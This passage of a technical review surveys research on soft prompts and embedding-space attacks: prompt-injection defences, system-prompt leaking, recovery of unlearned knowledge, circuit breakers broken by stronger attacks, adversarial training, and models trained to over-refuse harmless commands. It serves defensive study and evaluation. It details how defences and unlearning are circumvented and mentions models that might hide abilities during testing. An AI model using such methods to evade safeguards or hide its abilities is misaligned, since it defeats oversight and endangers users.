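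The learned vectors stopped all the written attacks when placed at the end of the input, but they ruined the model's answers. On Llama 3.1, the win rate was 10.7% with one vector, 5.1% with five and 14.6% with twenty, compared with 28.4% to 29.0% when the vectors were at the start. An attack on AlpacaFarm counts as successful only if the reply begins with "hacked", so a garbled reply would count as a successful defence, which makes the perfect security score less impressive.

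The likely reason is that each position in the input can draw only on earlier positions. Vectors at the start can therefore affect how the model processes both the user's instruction and the document, whereas the model processes that text without any vectors placed at the end. The model also computes the first token of the reply directly from the last vector's position, so a vector there can easily disrupt the answer.

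SafeToken, the vector for reasoning models, worked only when placed after the request, but it was meant to preserve a refusal signal that the model had already produced. A defence against injection has to change which text the model follows as instructions, while still letting it write a different ordinary answer each time.

Different starting values may explain part of the contrast. SafeToken started as the embedding of a real word, whereas Chen and colleagues' standard method starts with large random vectors, which could do more damage when placed next to the reply. Chen and colleagues also don't report tuning their training settings for the end position.

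### Ignoring the text instead of processing it

A model can resist a planted instruction by treating it as ordinary data or by ignoring it. Attack success rates don't distinguish between the two, but the difference matters in tasks such as translation, where leaving out a sentence is a mistake. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,168 cases in which the two behaviours lead to different outputs. In one, the task is to list the universities in a document, and the planted text asks which state Stanford is in. A model that obeys answers "California", one that treats the question as data includes Stanford in its list, and one that ignores the question leaves Stanford out.

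The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The rows don't add up to 100% because some replies fit none of the categories and others both obey the text and treat it as data.

| Defence | Obeyed | Ignored | Treated as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |

On Qwen2.5 7B, DefensiveTokens raised the share of ignored text from 18.6% to 56.5%. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), a research note by the same team, covers the 574 cases in which undefended Llama 3.1 obeyed the planted text. With DefensiveTokens, the model treated the text as data in 27% of these cases and ignored it in 60%. With SecAlign, it treated the text as data in 54% and ignored it in 37%.

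The training targets probably encourage this behaviour, because they are answers to documents that never contained the planted text. They can't be the whole explanation, since SecAlign also trains on answers that follow only the user's instruction but suppresses much less.

Hermon and colleagues reduced the problem in a SecAlign model through further preference training that favoured processing the text over ignoring it. On document editing, a task not in this training, the share of ignored text fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the model still followed less than 1% of the planted instructions. They didn't try this on learned tokens. It may be harder there, because SecAlign's similar preference-based loss greatly reduced answer quality when Chen and colleagues applied it to a few vectors.

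How much the missing text matters depends on the application. If α is the probability that a suspicious passage is an attack, dropping it is the better choice when:

α > cost of losing the passage / (cost of losing the passage + cost of a hijack)

If a hijack is nine times as harmful as a lost passage, a system should drop a passage when the probability that it contains an injection exceeds 10%; if the harms are reversed, the threshold is 90%. An assistant that can move money should therefore drop text on much weaker suspicion than a translation service should. Developers can leave DefensiveTokens out where losing text is the greater risk, but they then lose the protection against injection.

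### Later tests in other languages and tasks

In *A Cross-Lingual Security Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Small Language Models*, Fuziwara Filho, de Aguiar and Traina (2026) trained five tokens on Portuguese medical questions and tested them with injections in five languages. On Qwen2.5 7B, the injections' success rate fell from 99.6% to 3.5% in Portuguese and from 99.2% to 1.7% in English. Phi-4 Mini stayed much more vulnerable, with rates between 15.4% and 26.0%. The protection carried over to languages absent from the training data, but the same seven types of attack appeared in training and testing, and Fuziwara Filho and colleagues didn't measure answer quality.

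*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis from October, used 20 such tokens in a system that turns several people's opinions into a consensus statement. In the attacks, one of the opinions is really an instruction to the model. Without a defence, attacks changed the statement's position in 57.9% of cases. The rate was 46% to 47% when either DefensiveTokens or SecAlign++ was added to a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to resist such attacks. The thesis doesn't separate the tokens' contribution from that of the fine-tuning.

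These figures may understate the tokens' effect, because the measure also counts other errors. A filter that removed 99.3% of the injected texts only lowered the rate to 47.7%, so most of the remaining changes can't have come from the model obeying those texts. Much of the problem was probably that the model applied the majority rule badly. The full system, which combined the filter with structured summaries and training in counting opinions, lowered the rate to 20.2%.

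### The missing outside test

None of these independent evaluations used an attack optimised against the learned tokens, so the 48.8% from Chen and colleagues' own GCG test remains the main evidence of how the tokens perform against a determined attacker. Stronger attacks might well succeed more often. In *SecOPD* (2026), a model with SecAlign-style training followed 28.9% of fixed injections on SEP, but an attacker trained against that model succeeded 94.0% of the time. The same kind of attacker succeeded only 9.0% of the time against a model trained with a newer method. Matching an older fine-tuning method on fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence is secure.

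Carlini and Sitawarin, two of the researchers behind DefensiveTokens, also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025), which showed that adaptive attacks could break 12 other defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Current models are still vulnerable. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood only 66% of attacks when the attacker used its full query budget.

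### Protecting a hidden system prompt

Developers also use soft prompts against prompt leaking, in which a user gets an application to reveal its hidden system prompt. Here the user is the attacker, but can't remove the defence because the operator runs the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms. On each platform, between 81% and 93.5% of the applications leaked their system prompt. About half of the applications that leaked had a written instruction to keep it secret.

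When an attack succeeded, the first generated token tended to give less attention to the secrecy instruction and more to the attacker's message. The team's defence, AREA, places a soft prompt directly after the secrecy instruction and before the user's message. Its loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

- −log(A_instruction / A_user) for harmless messages, where each A is the average attention that the first generated token gives to the tokens of that text
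- −log p of a fixed refusal sentence for attacks
- the difference between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the defence, for harmless messages

The first term rewards attention to the instruction, the second trains the refusal, and the third protects ordinary answers. Training used 200 harmless questions and 20 attacks and took about nine minutes per system prompt on one graphics processor.

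The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model gave both scores on a scale from 1 to 10. PromptObfuscation also uses a soft prompt, but in place of the written system prompt. SysVec replaces the system prompt with a vector added inside the model.

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 |
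| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 |

Replacing the system prompt with learned vectors leaves no text to copy, but the vectors have to reproduce all of the prompt's rules from a limited set of examples. AREA keeps the original text, which probably explains its better answers.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues also tested AREA against adaptive attacks. It held up well against those written to exploit its design, with leakage scores of 1.00 to 1.34. It did worse when another model kept rewriting the attacks and the researchers selected the best attempts by comparing the replies with the real system prompt. After 90 rounds, the replies' similarity in meaning to the system prompt had risen to about 0.67 out of 1, though most leaks were paraphrases. A real attacker couldn't make that comparison, so this is close to a worst case for attacks of this kind.

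The team also tried AREA in three working agents, where it reduced leakage without much loss of function. The agent software couldn't accept learned vectors, so the team first converted the soft prompt into real tokens. Those results are therefore only indirect evidence about the learned vectors.

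## Learned prompts as detectors and as tests for hidden abilities

A soft prompt can also extract information from a fixed model. A detector uses one to make the model classify a text, for example as harmful or harmless. A test for hidden abilities uses one to bring out something the model doesn't show in normal use, such as facts its developers tried to remove. In both cases, the result may reflect what the model already contains or what the prompt learned from its own training data.

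### Turning a general model into a classifier

A language model can sort texts into two classes if a different next token stands for each class. The prompt-tuning loss stays the same, but the inputs x are labelled texts and the target y is a single word, "Yes" for a toxic text and "No" for a harmless one. If the trained model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" a probability of 0.02 for a new text, the software classes the text as toxic because "Yes" is more probable than "No", even though most of the probability goes to other words.

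*You Only Prompt Once* (He, Zannettou and colleagues, 2023) tested this on two older model families, GPT-2 and T5. It used five public datasets, each with equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts. The main measure was the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged texts that are toxic and recall R is the share of toxic texts that are flagged. Flagging every text in a balanced dataset gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and so an F1 score of 0.667.

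The table shows average scores over the five datasets. The written question asked the model whether the text contained rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language.

| Model | Written question | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.111 | 0.583 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.145 | 0.795 |
| T5 small | 0.165 | 0.766 |
| T5 base | 0.169 | 0.805 |
| T5 large | 0.630 | 0.772 |

Three ready-made toxicity classifiers averaged between 0.620 and 0.690, with Google's Perspective API scoring highest. The best soft prompt beat all three on four of the datasets. Training could also fail badly, as when GPT-2 medium scored 0.016 on one dataset.

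The comparison gives the soft prompts an advantage, because each was trained on the dataset it was tested on, and the datasets define toxicity differently. When He and colleagues trained a prompt for T5 base on one dataset and tested it on another, the scores ranged from 0.297 to 0.733. Only three of the 20 pairings beat the 0.667 that a classifier would get by flagging everything. But adapting to a new definition takes little data. With 500 labelled examples per dataset, T5 base averaged 0.760 on the four larger datasets.

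He and colleagues also tried two text-generation tasks. In the first, the model copies a text without the toxic parts, and software finds the toxic passages by comparing the copy with the original. In the second, the model rewrites a toxic text politely. For both tasks they used prefix tuning, which learns vectors at every layer, because it worked better.

In finding toxic passages, T5 large with a learned prefix reached an F1 score of 0.643, compared with 0.640 for the best fine-tuned baseline, SPAN-BERT. Training the prefix took about a quarter as long as training SPAN-BERT, but the prefix went through the data only five times and SPAN-BERT 100 times. In rewriting toxic text, the prefix lowered the average toxicity score from 0.775 to 0.213. DetoxBART, a fine-tuned model, lowered it to 0.180 but changed the wording more. Of the prefix's 88 rewrites that were still highly toxic, 52 repeated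 the original.

Disguising the toxic words with repeated letters or inserted spaces lowered the classifier's accuracy on 100 posts only from 98% to 97%. All 100 posts were toxic, so this test could not measure false alarms. In the passage-finding task, the same kind of change left the result unchanged for only 57 of 100 posts. He and colleagues report no adaptive attacks. Researchers have also used soft prompts to test how reliable detectors of AI-written text are.

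### Judges trained on human ratings

Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) applied the technique to current models in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*. They trained 32 vectors per task so that four open-weight models would rate shopping chatbots' replies as people do. Three annotators had scored each reply from 1 to 5 for toxicity, bias and personalisation, and the rounded average of their scores was the training target. The team measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement.

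With only a short written rubric, the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, had an alpha of −0.754 for toxicity. Adding the learned vectors raised it to 0.735. A better text prompt could achieve much of this kind of gain. Giving the 9-billion-weight Qwen model the annotators' longer guideline instead of the short rubric raised its alpha for toxicity from −0.398 to 0.757. The learned vectors did better still, but their advantage over the longer guideline was much smaller than their advantage over the short rubric.

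With its learned vectors, the 9-billion-weight model also agreed with the annotators more closely on all three qualities than two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, did. The OpenAI models had only the short rubric, not the 9,615 training examples, and might have done better with them.

Some of the benefit came from correcting how the models used the scale. Llama 3.1 8B had partly inverted it, and just reversing the model's toxicity scores raised its alpha from −0.539 to 0.391. Even untrained random vectors sometimes improved on the worst baselines, perhaps because any disturbance stopped the models from giving nearly every reply the same score. The trained vectors outperformed the random ones in nearly all conditions, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the gains.

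The toxicity prompts also transferred in part to ToxiGen, a set of short texts from outside the shopping domain. Alpha on ToxiGen was 0.619 for the larger Qwen model and 0.410 for Llama 3.1 8B. Without learned vectors, three of the four models had negative values. Janusko and colleagues leave open whether the vectors add information about the task or mainly organise what the model already represents.

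### Reading the activations instead

A detector can also take its evidence directly from a model's inner layers. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, built such a detector, called SIREN, in four steps:

1. Run a text through a fixed model and average each layer's activations over the text's tokens.
2. For each layer, train a linear classifier to separate harmful from safe texts, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. Keep the neurons with the largest weights.
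3. Multiply the kept activations by a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how well that layer's classifier did on separate validation data.
4. Join the results from all layers and train a small neural network to make the final decision.

If the layers' F1 scores range from 0.70 to 0.79, for example, a layer that scores 0.76 gets a weight of (0.76 − 0.70) / (0.79 − 0.70) = 0.67. The relevant information was concentrated in a few neurons. For Llama 3.2 1B, 571 of about 32,700 neurons were enough for an F1 score of 84.0, compared with 85.8 at the best setting.

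The main alternative is a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to write a verdict on a text. The table compares SIREN with guard models built from the same general models. Each score is the mean of the F1 scores for the harmful and safe classes, averaged over seven safety benchmarks, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Underlying model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
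| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

SIREN was trained on the training portions of these benchmarks, which probably helped it. It also outscored the 8-billion-weight guard model by an average of 11.2 points on a benchmark it was not trained on, which consists of reasoning models' chains of thought.

Jiao and colleagues did not include a soft prompt in their comparison, and the soft-prompt detectors were evaluated on different tests, so nobody can rank the two approaches from these scores. Their training requirements are easier to compare. Janusko and colleagues' 32 vectors for Llama 3.1 8B contain about 131,000 numbers, whereas SIREN trains 14 million for a model half that size. Training SIREN still takes only six hours on one data-centre graphics processor.

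SIREN runs the text through the model once. Jiao and colleagues calculate that a guard model needs about four times as much computation, because it generates its verdict token by token. A soft-prompt classifier also needs only one run if the software takes the verdict from the next-token probabilities. If the model is already processing the text to answer it, SIREN can use those activations with almost no extra computation, whereas a soft prompt in front of the text changes the activations and so requires a separate run. Placing the vectors after the text would avoid most of that extra computation, because the model could reuse its earlier computations.

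### Recovering what a model was trained to forget

Machine unlearning is training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model without rebuilding it from scratch. Developers might use it to remove private data, copyrighted books or instructions for making weapons. A model that no longer answers questions on a topic may have lost the knowledge or may only have learned not to express it.

Schwinn and colleagues used embedding-space attacks to distinguish between these possibilities. Their first test used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On 55 questions with short answers, the original Llama 2 got 34.5% right and the unlearned version 3.6%. They trained the attack vectors to make the model start its reply by agreeing to answer. These target openings did not contain the answer, so the vectors could not simply store it.

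The table shows how often the unlearned model gave the right answer under attack. For the "all layers" rows, the team also converted the activations of inner layers into text and searched it for the answer.

| Attack | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, normal output | 20.0% | 16.4% | 14.5% |
| Universal, normal output | 25.5% | 25.5% | 16.4% |
| Individual, all layers | 25.5% | 21.8% | 20.0% |
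| Universal, all layers | 30.9% | 30.9% | 25.5% |

The best result, 30.9%, is close to the original model's 34.5%, a difference of two questions in a set of only 55, but it depends on reading the inner layers. The attack recovered at most 25.5% from the model's normal output. The scores under attack are also cumulative, while the original model had one try per question.

Longer prompts did worse, and individual attacks did worse than universal ones. Schwinn and colleagues attribute both patterns to overfitting. If the vectors were supplying the answers, one would expect the opposite, since more vectors could hold more information. A universal prompt trained on a quarter of the questions also recovered 28.6% of the answers to the rest.

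Much of the knowledge was accessible without any attack on the embeddings. With 100 replies sampled per question at a high randomness setting, the unlearned model gave the right answer at least once for 27.8% of questions. Combining sampling with the attack raised this to 38.2%, higher than the original model's single-try score. Repeated sampling adds no learned information, so it avoids the problem of a prompt that contains the answer, but it gives the model more chances to guess correctly.

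The second test used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. Schwinn and colleagues taught these facts to Llama 2 and then used two methods to make it forget 1% of them. The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures, from 0 to 1, how many words a reply shares with the correct answer.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Individual attack | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.28 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.50–0.53 |
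| Gradient difference | 0.26 | 0.51–0.53 | 0.52–0.54 |

The target was always "Sure, the answer is", so here too the training gave the vectors no facts about the authors. On unseen questions, universal prompts scored up to 0.52. However, a reply can score well by sharing many words with the correct answer and still get the crucial fact wrong. An attack that restored only the right style of answer would also raise the score.

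### When the prompt supplies the answer

In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a test that looked stricter but was uninformative. For each question, they trained a soft prompt until the model produced the exact correct answer, doubling the number of vectors in the prompt whenever training failed. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, the unlearned model should have needed more vectors than the model that still had it.

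The test covered seven unlearning methods on TOFU, as well as a model that had never learned about the invented authors. The table gives the average number of vectors needed.

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never taught the facts | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Taught the facts | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Taught, then unlearned | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The number of vectors needed is a coarse measure and varied a lot between questions, so small differences could have gone unnoticed. But a model that never had the facts should have needed clearly more vectors than the others, and it didn't. With longer training, one or two vectors were enough for every answer. A single vector could also make a model produce 150 random characters that it could not have known in advance.

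Chen, Xu and colleagues used a different target from Schwinn and colleagues. They trained the vectors on the answer itself, which even a single vector can store. Their results don't show that an attack whose target omits the answer would succeed equally well on a model that never learned it.

Text prompts can cause the same problem. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) examines a test in which other researchers used fewer than ten examples to optimise a 100-token prefix. A prefix that long may give the model new information about the topic, so its success doesn't show whether the model already had the knowledge.

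Testing on unseen questions only partly solves this, because a prompt can learn patterns that help with those too. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) demonstrated this with BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. For each of 41 relations, such as place of birth, they trained vectors on known facts so that BERT would complete sentences about other people or things. This raised accuracy on unseen facts to 48.6%, from 42.2% for the best earlier method.

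They then measured how many of the unseen facts a simple word-counting classifier could predict from the training facts alone, without a language model. It got 24.6% right, compared with 17.3% for always giving the most common answer to each type of question. For manufacturers it reached 62.0%, because it could learn that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe. A large part of what looked like recalled knowledge could therefore have come from the training facts.

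Zhong and colleagues also trained prompts on two damaged versions of BERT as controls, one with random weights throughout and one with random embeddings only. Prompts are easier to train on the second, so it is less likely to understate what a prompt can learn. The learned prompts still beat earlier methods on the test questions that these controls couldn't answer, which is better evidence that the prompts brought out knowledge stored in BERT.

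The same concern applies to measurements of bias. *Soft-prompt Tuning for Large Language Models to Evaluate Bias* (2023) used learned prompts to compare how models treat different social groups, on the grounds that hand-written prompts bring in their writers' biases. Learned prompts avoid that source of error but can pick up patterns from the examples used to train them. In this study, the measured biases were generally consistent across training datasets, so this is less of a concern there.

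Tests of unlearning would be more convincing if they combined the designs of Schwinn and colleagues and of Chen, Xu and colleagues. A tester could train one universal prompt with a target that contains no facts, and score it only on questions not used in training it. They would run the same procedure, with the same number of tries, on three models: one that knows the facts, one trained to forget them and one that never learned them. The third model is easy to obtain with TOFU, because its facts are about fictional authors. If, for example, the attack gave a ROUGE-1 score of 0.53 on the unlearned model and 0.45 on the one that never learned the facts, only the difference of 0.08 would be evidence of remaining knowledge.

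### Prompt length as a measure of accessibility

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes using the number of vectors in a different way, to measure how easily a model can reach a behaviour. A behaviour that needs one vector is close to what the model already does, while one that needs hundreds is distant. Write L(n) for the loss on a task after training n vectors. Nordby defines two distances:

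- the smallest n for which L(n) is at or below a chosen threshold
- the smallest n after which another vector no longer improves the loss by a meaningful amount

The experiments mostly use the second definition, because the tasks have no natural threshold for success. They cover small Pythia models with 70 to 410 million weights. The table shows the loss for three tasks on the 160-million-weight model.

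| Number of vectors | Repeat one token | Find a path on a grid | Predict chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 3.80 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.177 | 1.08 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 0.0007 | 0.673 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.593 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.611 | 1.01 |
| 1,024 | – | – | 0.910 |

Very few learned vectors are needed to make the model repeat a token, whereas its loss on chess games keeps falling with hundreds of them. Even then, the model struggled to produce legal moves. A loss of 0.910 corresponds to an average probability of about 40% for each correct token. Much of the improvement may have come from learning the format of the game records, so a falling loss does not necessarily mean that the model is getting better at playing chess.

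Nordby also tested how far a soft prompt could undo chat training. On ordinary web text, TinyLlama's chat version had a loss of 2.334, compared with 2.310 for the version before chat training. A soft prompt of 64 vectors lowered these losses to 2.294 and 2.285, removing most of the difference. In sample conversations, the chat model also complied more readily with questionable requests when given the soft prompt. However, the differences in loss are tiny, and the model kept some of its chat behaviour.

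The measure is meant partly for future models that might conceal their abilities during testing. Nordby argues that such a model could not hide them from a soft prompt, because gradient descent built the model and can trace how its parts affect the output. This claim is too strong. Some abilities may be impossible to elicit without changing the weights, and optimisation can fail to find a prompt that would work, so a failed search is weak evidence that an ability is absent.

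The number of vectors needed also depends on how long the prompts are trained. Nordby had limited computing power and could not train most prompts to completion, which may explain why 64 vectors did slightly worse than 16 at finding paths. In the experiments by Chen, Xu and colleagues, three to six vectors were needed on average when training was limited to 3,000 steps, but only one or two when the limit was raised to 10,000. Two models' distances are comparable only if their prompts were trained equally thoroughly.

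For chess and pathfinding, Nordby trained a small network to produce each vector from facts about the example, such as the players' ratings, instead of training the vectors directly. This gives each vector more trainable numbers than an ordinary soft prompt has, so the counts for these tasks aren't directly comparable with the others.

### Soft prompts in capability tests

A short prompt with little training is less likely to teach a model new facts. Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) use this in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* to make benchmarks fairer to base models, which have had no chat training. A base model may know that Berlin is Germany's capital but still score zero because it wrote "It is Berlin" where the benchmark expected "#### Berlin".

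Their method trains ten vectors on a benchmark's training questions for about 80 steps, which takes a minute and a half for a model with 7 billion weights. In a blog post about the work, Erkan explains that the team tracked two scores during training, one for knowledge (whether the answer was correct, in any format) and one for format (whether the answer was correctly formatted, even if wrong). The share of correctly formatted answers rose to between 90% and 100%, while the knowledge score stayed flat. The team stopped at step 80 partly because knowledge had not risen by then, so the result does not show that longer training would be equally safe.

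Tracking the two scores separately is a useful control because it shows what the prompt has changed. Soft-prompt tuning also makes the base models' scores more useful to developers. With ordinary prompting, it took about 11 swaps of neighbouring models to turn the base models' ranking into their ranking after chat training. After soft-prompt tuning, the two rankings agreed much more closely.

It is easier to bring out an ability in a base model that gets the format wrong than in a model that has learned to withhold it. The Elicitation Game (2025) compared ways to bring out abilities that researchers had deliberately hidden in models, and fine-tuning was the most reliable. But fine-tuning can teach a model new things, so it needs controls at least as strict as those for soft prompts.

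*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) contains one such control. The researchers applied unlearning to models' hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. Fine-tuning on a few examples about one subject also restored answers about the other. Biology examples can't supply facts about computer security, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights. This agrees with a survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), which concludes that current gradient-based methods suppress knowledge without removing it. The survey also warns that each recovery test covers only one way of getting the knowledge back, so a model that passes may still reveal it through another.

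## Stress tests of defences and training on embedding attacks

Researchers have used embedding-space attacks to test other defences, and then to train models to resist text attacks better. The tests showed that one prominent defence from 2024 was much weaker than first reported. The training has sharply reduced the success of several text attacks, though it usually makes the models somewhat less useful. It does not guarantee any protection against an attacker who can insert arbitrary vectors.

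### Circuit breakers

An attacker who gets past a model's refusal can still reach the harmful knowledge. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disrupt the harmful reply itself. They fine-tune a model so that its activations during such a reply no longer resemble the original ones. Write a for the original model's activations on a text and b for the new model's. The loss is a weighted sum of two terms:

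- for harmful replies, the cosine similarity of a and b, or zero if that is negative
- for ordinary text, the length of the difference a − b

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The first term turns the activations away from the direction that led to the harmful reply, so the model stops partway or produces something incoherent. The second term keeps ordinary answers unchanged.

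This training needs examples of harmful replies but none of attacks, and Zou and colleagues argued that it should therefore work against new attacks. On HarmBench requests, it cut the success rate of an embedding-space attack from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral 7B and from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama 3 8B. Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, fell by less than 0.1 on both models.

### The same test with a stronger attack

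Schwinn and Geisler (2024) found these results suspicious in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. In other fields, attackers who can change a model's continuous input without limit normally succeed every time, so a low success rate suggests that the attack is weak. Schwinn and Geisler reran the test on the two models that Zou and colleagues had released.

| Evaluation | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
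|---|---|---|
| Original test | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better optimisation and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, counting any of 20 replies | 100% | 100% |

The original attack was very sensitive to the size of its optimisation steps. It also started from a meaningless string, and the models went back to repeating that string after producing the target opening. Schwinn and Geisler fixed both problems without tuning their changes, then collected replies throughout the optimisation instead of judging only one.

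Counting an attack as successful if any of 20 replies succeeded nearly doubled the success rates, but it also gave the judge model more chances to err. However, a manual check of 20 replies found one that the judge had wrongly counted as a success, while a check of 20 supposed failures found three real successes. The single-reply rates, which don't depend on this way of counting, are already more than three times the original rates.

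The defence may still have had some effect, since the weaker attack reached 92.1% on the undefended Mistral, while the stronger attack reached only 57.2% on the defended one. The final row doesn't show whether it did, because the same protocol also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers.

Both teams call this threat unrealistically strong, though Schwinn and Geisler say so only of proprietary models, whose users can only send text. They consider the attack relevant mainly to open-weight models, but recommend it more generally as a sanity check. If an attack with no limits fails, the tester should suspect a fault in the attack before crediting the defence, and if it succeeds, the tester still has to find out whether a text attack would also succeed.

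Defences that only read activations need a similar check. Zou and colleagues also tried a small classifier that reads the activations and stops the reply when it detects harm. The original embedding attack succeeded against it 13.0% of the time on Mistral and 12.2% on Llama 3, about as often as against circuit breakers, but the attack was not designed to evade the classifier. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes later attacks that optimise for both a harmful reply and harmless-looking activations, and that systematically got past leading defences of this type. SIREN, the detector that combines evidence from every layer, would have to withstand such an attack before anyone could rely on it against a user who has the weights.

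### Training against the worst perturbation

In adversarial training, developers attack a model during its training and teach it to respond well anyway. R2D2, an early version for chat models, uses GCG to search for text suffixes, which takes a lot of computation for every training example. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced the text search with an embedding-space attack.

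Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), solves one optimisation problem inside another. Take a harmful request x with embeddings E(x), a refusal r and a harmful reply h. The inner problem looks for the most damaging perturbation δ, which adds one vector to each token's embedding:

maximise over δ: log p(h | E(x) + δ), where no token's vector moves further than ε

The outer problem then changes the model's weights θ, using that perturbation δ* and a harmless question q with a good answer u:

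minimise over θ: −log p(r | E(x) + δ*) + log p(h | E(x) + δ*) − log p(u | q)

The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely under attack. The third protects ordinary answers. After each update the software attacks the new weights, so the model doesn't just learn to resist a fixed set of perturbations. For the models with 7 billion weights, the radius ε was 5% to 7.5% of the length of an average token embedding.

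A variant called CAPO leaves out the harmless questions. It only trains the model to favour the refusal over the harmful reply by a certain margin, measured relative to the original model's probabilities, which discourages the new model from drifting too far.

Finding one perturbation takes 20 forward and backward passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for a suffix in R2D2. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needed about 300 times as many passes as CAPO and about 700 times as many as CAT.

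Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models with text attacks on 40 HarmBench requests. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. The last column shows how many harmless requests the model answered out of 40, all worded as commands. Each cell gives the results before and after training.

| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench | Harmless commands answered |
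|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 8.14 → 7.39 | 97.5% → 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 8.14 → 7.53 | 97.5% → 90% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 6.74 → 5.81 | 100% → 100% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% | 7.28 → 5.51 | 100% → 99% |

Training on perturbed embeddings protected models well against two text attacks, GCG and AutoDAN. Protection against a third, PAIR, was inconsistent, and conversation quality fell on every model. The perturbations seem to cause the improvement, because the same CAPO fine-tuning without them left GCG's success rate almost unchanged.

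The R2D2 version of Zephyr answered only 42.5% of the harmless commands. It refused a command to tell a story but agreed when asked politely, and the same change of wording also got it to answer a request about bombs. Harmful training requests tend to be commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse requests because they were phrased as commands. The learned safety prompts of Zheng and colleagues had a similar problem when trained on commands. Standard knowledge benchmarks don't detect this problem because they usually leave out the chat format in which the refusals occur.

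### Perturbing the inner layers

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to a model's inner activations. During training, the attacker perturbs activations at several layers, within a limit for each layer, to make a particular harmful reply likely. Inner layers represent a text more abstractly than its embeddings do, so Sheshadri and colleagues expected training there to affect the unwanted behaviour more directly.

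The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. The last column gives results for embedding and latent perturbations combined. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, and in a many-shot attack, they fill the prompt with examples of compliance.

| Test | Original model | Further refusal training | With both perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
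| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU score | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

Ordinary refusal training produced most of the improvement against every attack except PAIR. Adding the perturbations reduced the remaining successes by at least half and lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. Training with them took nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training alone. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2, R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. The team could still jailbreak the Llama 3 model by hand, and they warn that false positives may account for most of the counted successes in some cases, so the true success rates could be lower.

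### Why a radius helps against text but not against free vectors

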